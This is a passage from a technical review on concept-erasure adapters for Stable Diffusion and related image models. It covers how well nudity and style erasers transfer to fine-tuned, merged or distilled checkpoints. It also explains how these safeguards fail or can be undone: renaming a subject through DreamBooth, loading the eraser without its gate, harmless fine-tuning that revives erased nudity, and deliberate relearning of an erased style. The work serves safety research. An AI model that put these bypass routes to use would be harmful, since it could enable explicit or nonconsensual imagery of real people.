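The one direct test of an erasure LoRA on changed weights used newer models than Stable Diffusion v1. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) studied models distilled to generate a picture in about four steps instead of 28 or 50. They trained an EraseAnything eraser on the slower original and loaded it onto the distilled copy. They also trained another EraseAnything eraser directly on the copy.

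The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity, over 1,000 explicit prompts.

| Original and its faster copy | Original, erased | Copy, no eraser | Copy, eraser trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Dev, distilled by Ziv and Sharif | 8.2% | 32.8% | 16.3% |
| SD3.5 Large and SD3.5 Turbo | 14.8% | 32.3% | 29.9% |

The transferred eraser did better than the one trained on the copy, but neither made the copy as safe as the erased original. The paper shows the transferred eraser's results only in a chart, but its ranking puts the nudity rates between 8.2% and 16.3% for FLUX and between 14.8% and 29.9% for SD3.5. So the transfer at least halved the nudity on the FLUX copy, while its benefit on SD3.5 Turbo could be large or quite small.

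This is the best evidence that an erasure adapter can still work after the weights change, and it suggests that an eraser trained on the new model isn't necessarily better. But the reason may be specific to distillation. The eraser trains on the difference between a model's predictions with and without the word "nudity". Ziv and Sharif argue that building guidance into the faster model distorts this difference, so the original model gives a cleaner training signal. Most fine-tunes and merges of Stable Diffusion v1 still apply guidance from outside the model, so retraining the eraser on them shouldn't have this problem.

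The same study also measured how far that difference had rotated, and found a cosine between original and copy of 0.64 for FLUX and 0.30 for SD3.5. In the two-dimensional layer, a cosine of 0.64 would leave 77% of the signal, yet the eraser at least halved the nudity on the FLUX copy. The study compared outputs of the whole network, and the inputs to individual layers may have moved much less. A large rotation at the output therefore does not establish that a transferred eraser will fail.

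An eraser's strength may need adjusting even where its direction is right. Under random weight changes of the same relative size, SD3.5 Turbo's predictions changed about 2.3 times as much as SD3.5 Large's, while the FLUX copy's changed almost exactly as much as its original's. An eraser that is harmless on the base model could therefore damage a heavily altered checkpoint at the same strength.

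## When the fine-tune has strengthened or renamed the concept

A fine-tune can make a base-model eraser fail even if the concept's direction stays the same. If someone trains a checkpoint on many pictures of the concept, the model may draw it more strongly than the base model did, and the eraser's correction is then too small. A DreamBooth user can also teach the model a new word for the concept that the eraser wasn't trained on. Raising the adapter strength can compensate for a stronger concept, though it makes other pictures somewhat worse, and it works poorly against a new name.

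### A correction that stays the same size

In the two-dimensional layer from the previous section, the base model passes the concept through with a weight of 1 and the eraser subtracts 1. Suppose fine-tuning raises the layer's weight for the concept to 1.5 and changes nothing else. With the eraser at strength $s$, the layer now computes

$$(x_1,\,x_2)\;\longmapsto\;\big((1.5-s)\,x_1,\;x_2\big)$$

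The concept's input vector is still $(1,0)$. The output is $(0.5, 0)$ at adapter strength 1 and $(0,0)$ at strength 1.5. Raising the strength therefore completes the erasure here, but it can't do so when the concept's direction has changed.

A remainder of 0.5 may be enough for the model to draw the concept, because guidance amplifies the prompt's remaining effect. Lyu's images use a guidance scale of 7.5. If half of the concept's original effect on the noise prediction survived, guidance would push the image towards the concept as strongly as a scale of 3.75 does on the unedited base model. Stable Diffusion usually still follows the prompt at 3.75.

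How well the eraser works also depends on where in the network the concept became stronger. If an earlier layer sends $(1.5, 0)$ into the unchanged layer, the dot product $v_{\text{reg}}\cdot x$ rises to 1.5, and the eraser removes everything at strength 1. The correction grows with the layer's input but not with the layer's own weights. This is a weakness of erasers confined to the key and value matrices. On a checkpoint with the base model's text encoder, their input for a given prompt is the same as in the base model, so they make the same correction however strongly the fine-tuned matrices respond to the word. SPM also has pairs in other U-Net layers, which can partly compensate because their input carries the strengthened concept.

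The erasing objective should provide some margin. Write $d$ for the difference that the concept's name makes to the base model's noise prediction. The objective asks for a correction of $-(1+\eta)\,d$, so any $\eta$ above zero aims past complete removal. If fine-tuning multiplies the concept's effect by $g$, and the correction scales evenly with strength, the remainder is

$$\big(g - s(1+\eta)\big)\,d$$

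At strength 1, an eraser trained with $\eta=1$ could then handle a concept twice as strong as in the base model, and one trained with $\eta=3$ could handle a concept four times as strong. Real erasers fall well short of this. When Lyu and colleagues raised $\eta$ from 1 to 10 for Snoopy on SD v1.4, the intended correction grew from $2d$ to $11d$, but the share of images that CLIP still labelled "Snoopy" fell only from 80% to 59%. By that measure, the eraser misses its training target even on the base model, so the margin in the formula is unreliable.

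### The nudity eraser that failed at strength 1

Lyu and colleagues report one failure that looks like under-correction. Their prompt describes a shirtless Arthur Pendragon flirting with his knight. On DreamShaper, their nudity eraser failed to clothe the characters at a strength of 1.0 and succeeded only at 2.0. They describe this as a general problem with community models, but the figure shows only DreamShaper and this one prompt.

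One explanation is that DreamShaper's fine-tuning made bare skin more likely, which is plausible because DreamShaper was also the hardest model for Zhang's erased text encoder. But the same supplement already lists a strength of 2.0 for nudity. If Lyu's team also used 2.0 on SD v1.4, the failed run on DreamShaper used half the usual strength and the successful run used the usual strength. The example would then show no loss from transfer.

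The supplement doesn't make clear which strength produced the SD v1.4 picture. It contrasts the two models when describing the failure, which suggests that a strength of 1.0 was enough on the base model, but the settings suggest 2.0.

The reported success on ChilloutMix fits the second reading better. ChilloutMix is tuned to produce nudity, so if a stronger concept were the main obstacle, erasure should have been at least as difficult there as on DreamShaper. The supplement doesn't give the strength used for the ChilloutMix images either. If the team used 2.0 throughout, the two results agree, and the eraser worked on both checkpoints at the strength meant for the base model. But the prompts also differ, and a single failure could come from the prompt rather than the checkpoint.

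It is also unclear whether a strength of 2.0 multiplies the gate's value, which never exceeds 1 on its own, or replaces it. Lyu's team recommends doubling the gate value for styles, but for nudity the supplement only gives the value as 2.0. The choice matters because many I2P prompts don't mention nudity. For a prompt whose similarity to "nudity" is 0.4, multiplying gives a strength of 0.8 and replacing gives 2.

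Lyu's team has released the trained nudity eraser for SD v1, so anyone with the models could check this. They could run the eraser on SD v1.4, DreamShaper and ChilloutMix at strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2 with the same I2P prompts, then count detections on each. Without such a test, the DreamShaper example is weak evidence that the checkpoint needs a stronger correction than the base model, and no evidence that doubling the strength is right for other checkpoints.

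### What extra strength costs other concepts

In the two-dimensional layer, a neighbouring concept that arrives as $(0.6, 0.8)$ shares part of the target's direction. Without the eraser, the fine-tuned layer turns it into $(0.9, 0.8)$. The eraser subtracts 0.6 from the first component at strength 1 and 0.9 at strength 1.5, which leaves $(0, 0.8)$. Strength 1.5, which fully erases the target, therefore also does more damage to its neighbour than strength 1.

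Lyu et al. don't report how loading strength affects neighbouring concepts. The closest evidence is their test of the training setting $\eta$ on SD v1.4, with Snoopy erased.

| Measure | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=3$ | $\eta=10$ | Change from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy, CLIP score | 55.48 | 52.86 | 50.59 | −9% |
| Mickey, FID | 28.39 | 28.90 | 29.80 | +5% |
| Pikachu, FID | 18.61 | 21.40 | 22.29 | +20% |
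| Dog, FID | 10.11 | 11.65 | 12.57 | +24% |
| Legislator, FID | 7.40 | 8.66 | 10.08 | +36% |

The damage is small in absolute terms, but these figures probably understate how much a higher loading strength would cause. Training with a larger $\eta$ still includes the anchoring loss, which limits changes to other concepts. Loading strength is applied after training, so it scales the wanted and unwanted parts of the correction alike. For small changes, doubling it doubles the shift in another concept's noise prediction and quadruples the squared error that the anchoring loss limited during training.

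Lyu and colleagues also erased Mickey with and without SPM's two safeguards, anchoring and the gate. The unedited model's CLIP score for Mickey was 71.94.

| Safeguards | Mickey, CLIP score | Snoopy, FID | Dog, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.68 | 103.50 | 37.80 | 60.61 |
| Anchoring only | 53.67 | 50.33 | 16.52 | 27.29 |
| Gate only | 54.06 | 42.25 | 17.69 | 28.34 |
| Both | 63.04 | 31.28 | 7.40 | 10.67 |

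Each safeguard protects other concepts but weakens the measured erasure of Mickey. Raising the strength to restore that erasure sacrifices some of the protection. On the base model this may help little, because Lyu's team finds that Mickey is already visibly gone with both safeguards in place. On a checkpoint that draws Mickey more strongly, the extra strength could be necessary, but it would still damage other concepts.

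For artistic styles, Lyu's team says doubling the gate value improves erasure without compromising other concepts. They give no results at the normal gate value for comparison, so the effect of doubling on other concepts is unknown even on SD v1.4.

The cost should also depend on how much the concept overlaps with others. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* derives a minimum for it. Let $\kappa$ be the fraction of the target's region of activations that it shares with other concepts, and $\varepsilon$ the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target. The average shift $m$ in the activations for other concepts must then satisfy

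$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations move. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 0 doubles the minimum shift. On SD v1.4 the estimate of $\kappa$ was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. On a scale where the unedited model scores 100 for drawing neighbouring concepts, a very aggressive eraser called STEREO scored 32 after erasing castles and 2 after erasing dogs.

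None of the thirteen methods in that comparison scored both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for preserving neighbours. The comparison didn't include SPM, and its targets were all objects, so the numbers don't carry over to nudity or styles. The overlap can also change with the model. The estimated overlap for castles rose from 0.27 on SD v1.4 to 0.72 on SDXL. A fine-tune is a much smaller change of model than that, but it would still be safer to estimate $\kappa$ on the checkpoint itself.

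In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared thirteen methods, including SPM, on nudity, violence and horror. They too conclude that stronger erasure often lowers general image quality.

Too little strength also leaves visible signs. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which proposes a different erasing method, varied its scaling factor from −3 to −10. At −3, the weakest setting, pictures still contained the star patterns typical of Van Gogh. A user adjusting an eraser for a new checkpoint can raise the strength in small steps until such remnants disappear, and at each step compare pictures of neighbouring concepts with those from the unedited checkpoint. If the remnants persist while the rest of the picture gets worse, the concept has probably changed direction, and more strength won't help.

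### A familiar subject under a new word

DreamBooth raises a different problem, because the prompt may no longer name the concept. If someone fine-tunes SD v1.5 on pictures of Snoopy captioned "a [rare word] toy", and someone else loads a Snoopy eraser onto the result, the model can draw Snoopy from a prompt that doesn't name him.

SPM's gate would then open only partly. No token of "Snoopy" occurs in the prompt, so the gate depends on the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the name. That similarity can be below 0.5 even for a prompt that names the target, and it would probably be lower for one that doesn't. At a similarity of 0.3, the eraser would run at 30% strength, which in the two-dimensional layer leaves 0.7 of the concept even if fine-tuning hasn't strengthened it. This is an inference from the gate's formula, as nobody appears to have tested SPM on a DreamBooth subject.

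Multiplying the gate's value is a clumsy fix. A user would need a multiplier of 3.3 to reach full strength at a similarity of 0.3. The eraser would then run at 3.3 times its usual strength on every prompt that names Snoopy, and at 0.67 times on an unrelated prompt with a similarity of 0.2.

Opening the gate fully might not be enough either. The anchoring loss trains the eraser not to act on prompts whose text vectors are far from that of "Snoopy", and the rare word's vector may be that far away. The pairs outside cross-attention might still respond if the fine-tuned model forms Snoopy from much the same image features as the base model, but this too needs testing.

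Lyu and colleagues tested how erasing a name affects similar text, though only on SD v1.4 and with sample images. An eraser for "Mickey Mouse" also removed "Mickey", which has a similarity of 0.98 to the full name, but largely preserved "mouse", at 0.89. Their Snoopy eraser, tested on artificial text vectors with similarities to "Snoopy" from 0.7 to 0.99, affected broader visual patterns associated with him. A rare word used as the new name could easily fall below that range. Pham and colleagues found that ESD, which has no gate, erases similarly narrowly, so a new name is likely to be a problem for erasers in general.

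Computing a new eraser from the checkpoint's weights doesn't solve this by itself, because SPEED and AdaVD both start from the target's name. Running them with "Snoopy" would leave the rare word largely unaffected. They would need the rare word as a target, and the publisher of a general-purpose eraser usually doesn't know it, although the person who trained the checkpoint does.

Erasing the subject's whole class may be an option, because DreamBooth captions include the class name. For a prompt such as "a [rare word] dog", a dog eraser gets a complete token match, so its gate opens fully. Lyu's samples of half-human cats suggest that a class eraser can remove members that look unlike the base model's. However, a dog eraser would also remove every other dog the checkpoint can draw, so it is better suited to a service that wants to block all dogs than to one that wants to block a particular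 character.

The gate can also open when it shouldn't. If a user trains a checkpoint on their own dog under the name Snoopy, a Snoopy eraser runs at full strength on pictures of that dog. Lyu reports a milder failure on SD v1.4. The base model didn't draw Mickey when prompted for "a rendering of the Mickey", but the eraser still altered the picture because the prompt contained his name.

A prompt can get past the gate and produce nudity without using a new word for it. Chen's team generated images with SD v1.4 from two sets of prompts and had people label them. A text classifier rated every prompt from the message board 4chan as highly toxic, and 15.0% of the resulting images contained nudity. It rated only 1.2% of the prompts from the image-search site Lexica as highly toxic, but 13.8% of their images contained nudity. Toxicity isn't the same as CLIP similarity to "nudity", but the result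 shows that a prompt's tone can be a poor guide to what the image will contain. This is a reason to prefer a nudity eraser whose effect doesn't depend on the prompt's text, as Gandikota and colleagues recommend.

### Loading the eraser without its gate

When SD-WebUI, a popular interface, loads an SPM file as an ordinary LoRA, the gate is off, according to the instructions for the version of Lyu's code maintained by the model-sharing site CivitAI. The adapter then has the same strength for a prompt with the rare word as for one that names Snoopy. That removes one obstacle to erasing a renamed subject, but the effect of anchoring remains because it is part of the trained weights.

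This damages other concepts, and the damage grows as more erasers are added. With Snoopy, Mickey and Spongebob all erased from SD v1.4, Li and colleagues measured an FID for Hello Kitty of 47 with the gate and 85 without it, at a fixed strength of 1. With 50 celebrity erasers loaded, the CLIP score on ordinary captions was 26.3 with the gate and 16.2 without it, compared with 26.5 for the unedited model.

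Li's team didn't test strengths above 1, but the damage should be greater at those strengths. In SD-WebUI, a user who raises the nudity eraser's strength to 2.0 for DreamShaper applies it to every prompt, including one for an empty landscape.

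## Whether to erase before or after fine-tuning

A developer can erase a concept from the base model and publish the result for others to fine-tune. Alternatively, users can fine-tune the original base model and load the eraser afterwards. With $\Delta$ for the eraser's weight change, the two orders end with

- Erase first: $W_0 + \Delta + F$, where training starts from $W_0+\Delta$ and produces $F$
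- Fine-tune first: $W_0 + F^{*} + \Delta$, where training starts from $W_0$ and produces $F^{*}$

Fine-tuning first and then loading the eraser is a transfer, where $F^{*}$ is the difference $D$ between the checkpoint and its base. The two sums have the same form, but $F$, unlike $F^{*}$, is trained with the eraser in place, and in experiments it often cancels part of $\Delta$.

### Harmless training on an erased model

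Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, erased nudity from SD v1.4 with ESD and then fine-tuned the result on captioned pictures of Pokémon, which contain no people. They ran ESD both in its usual form, which changes the U-Net's own weights, and as a LoRA. The table gives the share of images that a classifier rated unsafe and the share in which a detector found exposed body parts, both before and after fine-tuning. The unedited model scores 73.58% and 33.36%.

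| Form of the eraser | Form of the fine-tune | Unsafe images | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net's own weights | U-Net's own weights | 9.20% → 13.6% | 1.80% → 2.88% |
| U-Net's own weights | LoRA | 9.20% → 8.92% | 1.80% → 2.28% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.90% → 20.02% | 0.74% → 5.78% |

The LoRA eraser worked better at first but lost far more of its effect after fine-tuning, with unsafe images rising fivefold and nudity nearly eightfold. In the middle row, unsafe images fell slightly, but Kim's team disregards small differences because the detector makes errors such as mistaking fruit for breasts. The erasure there was therefore about as good after fine-tuning as before.

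That row describes a common situation, in which a developer alters the base model and a user trains a LoRA on it. But the good result doesn't extend to other training data. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned erased copies of SD v1.4 on pictures of the same general kind as the erased concept. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In most runs they trained a LoRA for 1,000 steps. They use the term "concept resurgence" for the return of an erased concept. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier or vision-language model found the concept, before and after fine-tuning.

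| Eraser | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Cars, ships and birds | Violence, hate, harassment and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | not usable |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
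| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

ESD lost almost all of its effect on celebrities and objects after fine-tuning. UCE's effect hardly changed, even though Suriyakumar's team fine-tuned all the model's weights when testing it. UCE uses a formula to edit the key and value matrices so that a name produces the same response as a broader term such as "a celebrity". This works for names but not for violence or hate, where UCE left 64.9% of the images inappropriate before any fine-tuning.

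Very little training can bring back an erased concept. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps restored some of them. In under 1% of prompts, an erased object also appeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in a picture of an airplane.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) included two adapter-based erasers, SPM and Receler, in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They fine-tuned each erased model on up to ten related concepts in turn. For golf balls, these ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards, and a classifier screened out any training picture that showed a golf ball. Receler's erasure of objects and styles largely survived fine-tuning. In tests on 100 images per concept, golf balls rose from 0% to 4% and Van Gogh's style from 0% to 13%, but nudity rose from 0% to 61%. SPM had erased little of Van Gogh's style to begin with, since the classifier found it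 in 73% of images before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards.

Fine-tuning an erased model can harm people who never chose to produce nude images. Kim and colleagues report that an erased model could generate nude pictures of a particular person after DreamBooth training on that person's face. They withheld those results for ethical reasons.

### Why the concept returns

Fine-tuning might overwrite the eraser, and Kim's team found that it can also bring back an erased concept by adding weights that counteract the eraser. They trained a Pokémon LoRA on top of a nudity eraser, then subtracted that LoRA from the unedited base model. In sample images, the resulting model produced less nudity, even with a prompt for explicit nudity. Subtracting the eraser from the base model instead produced nudity from a merely suggestive prompt. The Pokémon LoRA had apparently learned something close to the inverse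 of the eraser.

Kim's team measured this with DreamBooth, though for only one prompt. They trained one LoRA on five pictures of sneakers with the eraser in place and another without it, then loaded each onto the plain base model. The LoRA trained with the eraser in place produced harmful images 62% of the time, and the other did so 32% of the time.

Some simple algebra accounts for both results. Suppose training on the erased model learns the same thing as training on the base model, minus a fraction $c$ of the eraser, so that $F = F^{*} - c\Delta$. Then

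$$W_0+\Delta+F = W_0+F^{*}+(1-c)\Delta, \qquad W_0+F = W_0+F^{*}-c\Delta$$

With the eraser in place, only $1-c$ of its strength remains. If the fine-tune is used without the eraser, it applies the eraser in reverse and makes nudity more likely than an ordinary fine-tune would. Real training won't produce an exact multiple of $\Delta$, but even partial cancellation can matter because an eraser's effect can disappear abruptly as its strength falls.

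In pictures generated every 200 steps of fine-tuning, nudity also came back before the Pokémon style appeared. Kim's team suggests that the weights first move back towards the original model. With small training sets, nudity came back early but then declined as the model overfitted to the few pictures. Large sets led to more nudity in the long run.

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a model simple enough to solve. A single matrix $W$ predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in a noisy image $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$, without a prompt. The matrix $P$ projects onto the directions that represent the concept, and successful erasure means $PW=0$. Ordinary training then minimises the squared error of the noise prediction. Its gradient along the erased directions works out to

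$$P\,\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx_t-\epsilon\|^2 \;=\; 2PW\Sigma_t-2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,P \;=\; -2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,P$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the noisy training images. This gradient isn't zero, whatever the images show. Training adds noise in every direction, including the erased ones, and the erased model fails to predict it there. Each step therefore pushes the weights away from zero in the erased directions.

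Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gradient that depends on the overlap between the erased directions and those that fine-tuning uses, and they conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. The direct calculation gives this result without assuming any overlap. Their measure of overlap is also the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that can have full rank only if the concept fills the whole space. Taken literally, the measure is zero in every realistic case, which makes the bound uninformative.

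Their second result concerns how far the weights move. If the fine-tuning images have variance $\lambda$ along an erased direction that is independent of the others, training to completion gives that direction the weight

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\alpha\lambda+1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=0.5$ this is 0.71 for $\lambda=1$ and 1.41 for $\lambda=0$. The weights change most in directions where the new images vary least, so leaving the concept out of the training set doesn't protect the erasure.

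However, weights can return without the concept reappearing in pictures. With $\lambda=0$, the retrained matrix removes everything along that direction as noise, so it would draw none of the concept. The linear model explains why training on harmless images disturbs erased weights, but not why Andrew Garfield's face comes back. His face probably returns because a real network draws many faces with the same weights, so training on other celebrities also repairs what the erasure damaged for him. This explanation is an inference, and Suriyakumar's team leaves open whether its analysis extends to nonlinear models.

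### Deliberate relearning and resistant erasers

A user may also want to restore the erased concept. In November 2026, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* tested how quickly a LoRA could restore Van Gogh's style to six erased versions of SD v1.4, with the erased weights frozen. The unedited model generated 2,000 training pictures in his style. Training lasted 100 steps with one picture per step, so each run used at most 100 of them.

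The table gives the share of test images in which a classifier did not find Van Gogh's style.

| Eraser | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 99% | 0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 72.5% |
| ESD | 90% | 1.5% to 18.5% |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | 1.5% to 18.5% |
| SPM | 53.5% | 1.5% to 18.5% |
| UCE | 43.5% | 1.5% to 18.5% |

The last four share a range because the paper gives their final scores only in a chart. CeFlune, the paper's own method, had fallen to 6.5% after 50 steps. The classifier counted the style as present if Van Gogh was among its top ten predictions, so these scores may overstate how fully the style returned. Even so, a method that resists harmless fine-tuning, as UCE did for celebrities, evidently won't necessarily resist training on the concept itself.

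AdvUnlearn's advantage may come from changing the text encoder, since the new LoRA changed only the U-Net's attention layers. The U-Net therefore had to relearn the style from text vectors that no longer represented "Van Gogh" in the usual way. AdvUnlearn also trains against attacks, which could have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. If the encoder is the reason, a fine-tune that also trains the encoder could undo the erasure more easily.

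Erasure can also prepare for later training. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, propose ResAlign, which simulates fine-tuning while it erases. It minimises

$$L_h(\theta) + a\,R(\theta) + b\,\big[L_h(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_h(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the erased model's weights and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ for the weights after simulated fine-tuning. $L_h$ is low when the model is bad at denoising harmful pictures, and $R$ penalises changes to the model's output on ordinary prompts. The bracket measures how much harmful ability fine-tuning restores. At $b=1$ the two $L_h(\theta)$ terms cancel, so the only remaining harm term is the one for the fine-tuned weights.

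ResAlign treats $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ as the point that best balances a low fine-tuning loss against staying close to $\theta$, because tracking how each simulated step depends on the starting weights would take too much memory. It also varies the simulated datasets, training methods and settings so that the protection isn't specific to one kind of fine-tune. Li and Gu's team reports that ResAlign stays safer than earlier methods after fine-tuning, including when the training set contains some harmful pictures.

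Methods that erase a concept before fine-tuning protect only checkpoints trained from the erased model. DreamShaper and Realistic Vision already exist and come from the ordinary base model, so the concept has to be erased from them afterwards.

### Training the eraser and the fine-tune separately

Kim's remedy, Modular LoRA, trains the eraser and the fine-tune as separate LoRAs on the plain base model, and the user adds both to that model when generating images. Because the fine-tune is trained without the eraser, it can't learn to cancel it. The eraser is also trained without the fine-tune, which makes this the nearest thing to a controlled test of transfer.

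Kim's team fine-tuned SD v1.4 on three sets of cartoon pictures. The Pokémon set has no people, the Naruto set has some, and the Danbooru set has 1,000 anime illustrations without nudity but sometimes with sexual overtones. They used two erasing methods, ESD and SDD. SDD trains the model to respond to the concept as it does to an empty prompt ($\eta=0$), while ESD trains it to move even further from the concept.

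In the table, "all weights" means that both the erasure and the later fine-tune changed the U-Net's own weights, and "LoRA" means that both were LoRAs. Nudity is the average percentage of images with exposed body parts over four sets of prompts. Harmful content is the percentage of images that a classifier rated inappropriate. Van Gogh is the CLIP score for prompts that name his paintings. Lower values are better throughout.

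| Concept and eraser | Order | Before fine-tuning | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, none | no erasure | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| Nudity, ESD | erase first, all weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| Nudity, ESD | erase first, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| Nudity, ESD | trained separately | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Nudity, SDD | erase first, all weights | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
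| Nudity, SDD | erase first, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| Nudity, SDD | trained separately | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Harmful content, none | no erasure | 82.0 | 74.7 | 81.0 | 83.4 |
| Harmful content, ESD | erase first, all weights | 46.9 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmful content, ESD | erase first, LoRA | 41.4 | 60.3 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| Harmful content, ESD | trained separately | 41.4 | 42.6 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
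| Van Gogh, none | no erasure | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.319 | 0.309 |
| Van Gogh, ESD | erase first, all weights | 0.173 | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.253 |
| Van Gogh, ESD | erase first, LoRA | 0.171 | 0.186 | 0.214 | 0.198 |
| Van Gogh, ESD | trained separately | 0.171 | 0.144 | 0.167 | 0.183 |

Separate training gave the best result in every column after fine-tuning, but comparing each fine-tune with and without the eraser is more useful for assessing transfer. On that comparison, SDD transferred with no loss and ESD with a small loss. The ESD eraser removed 92% of nudity on the base model, 95% on the Pokémon fine-tune, 86% on Naruto and 84% on Danbooru. The SDD eraser removed 93% on the base model and 96% to 97% on the three fine-tunes. These percentages assume that the fine-tunes without an eraser were otherwise the same.

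SDD's success is a little surprising, because its objective stops at neutral and so leaves no margin to absorb a change in the weights. The two erasers also used different learning rates, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the margin.

Harmful content was harder to erase. ESD removed half of it on the base model but only 43% on the Pokémon fine-tune and 37% on the other two. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the Van Gogh scores are ambiguous, because fine-tuning on cartoons simplifies the images, which by itself can lower their match with the titles of Van Gogh's paintings.

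Averages over the four prompt sets also obscure a weaker result on the I2P prompts. There, the ESD eraser reduced nudity from 28% to 7% on the base model but only from 20% to 13% on the Naruto fine-tune, slightly worse than the 11% from erasing first with a LoRA. The SDD eraser left 2%, so the weaker result is probably due to the ESD eraser rather than the order of erasing and fine-tuning.

Kim's team got more encouraging results on harmless prompts, which describe people but shouldn't lead to nudity. Fine-tuning on Danbooru raised nudity on these prompts from 14% to 23%, and the separately trained erasers cut it to 4% for ESD and 1% for SDD. An eraser in the U-Net can therefore suppress nudity that the user didn't request, even after a fine-tune has made it more common.

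Loading the eraser after fine-tuning doesn't seem to spoil what the fine-tune learned. For DreamBooth subjects, the likeness score was 0.492 with Modular LoRA and 0.479 with full fine-tuning. However, there is no score for the same fine-tune without an eraser, and the general quality scores cover only the erased base model.

### What Modular LoRA leaves untested

None of the three fine-tunes taught the model the target concept. On the main nudity prompts, all three fine-tuned models produced slightly less nudity than the base model even without an eraser, so the test provides little evidence about under-correction on a checkpoint like ChilloutMix. Each fine-tune also used only about 1,000 pictures or fewer, whereas a popular community checkpoint may combine many rounds of training on far more.

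Nobody appears to have run the variant of the November 2026 relearning experiment that could fill the first gap. The variant would involve training the Van Gogh LoRA on the plain base model instead of an erased one, loading a Van Gogh eraser afterwards, and measuring the style at several stages of training. If the eraser still worked after 100 training steps, erasing afterwards would have a clear advantage over erasing first, which failed with five of the six erasers.

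Kim's team didn't test merges either. Since the SDD eraser worked on both the Pokémon and the Naruto fine-tune, it would probably also work on a weighted sum of the two. An add-difference merge at full strength is a harder case, and a checkpoint with a dozen ancestors can be much further from the base model than either fine-tune. The same LoRA files would be enough to test both weighted-sum and add-difference merges.

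## What transfer means for distributing erasers

Kim's Modular LoRA, like SPM, keeps the eraser in a separate file, so it works only if someone loads that file whenever the checkpoint runs. The company running an image-generation website loads the eraser and users can't remove it, but people who download a checkpoint and run it on their own computers can leave the eraser out. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives this as the reason filters are often ineffective on open models.

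If erasers transfer well, a hosting company needs only one file per concept for thousands of checkpoints, including any that users upload later. For someone generating images at home, the same file is an optional filter. It is useful to a school, or to a designer who has to keep a rival's mascot out of a campaign, but anyone who wants the erased content can leave it off.

### How many models an eraser would have to cover

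The best counts come from Civitai, the most active site for sharing such models, which also runs its own image generator. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found 231,252 models there in January 2025. Only 9,948 were full checkpoints, and the rest were LoRAs and similar add-ons. The most popular model, the checkpoint Realistic Vision, had over 1.5 million downloads.

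Erasing a concept from each of the 9,948 checkpoints separately is feasible. SPEED erases nudity from SD v1.4 in 3.6 seconds, and at that rate editing all of them would take about ten GPU hours, though many have other base models and would take longer. Checking the edited checkpoints would take much longer, about 6,600 GPU hours for 800 images per checkpoint at 3 seconds each.

Add-ons strengthen the case for a transferable eraser. Pairing every checkpoint with every add-on gives 2.2 billion combinations. Many wouldn't load because the checkpoint and add-on have different base models, but users can also load several add-ons at once. Nobody can prepare an edit for each combination in advance, and computing one on request would roughly double the time it takes to generate an image. A transferable eraser needs no preparation for a new combination. Kim's experiments are the closest test of this,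 but they combined the eraser with only one other LoRA, on the plain base model.

Many of the add-ons depict real people. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to generate images of identifiable individuals. Most were on Civitai, and together they had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 they examined closely, 96% targeted women. Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 such add-ons on Civitai, using the site's own label for models of real people. Both counts predate Civitai's May 2025 ban on these models, which 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

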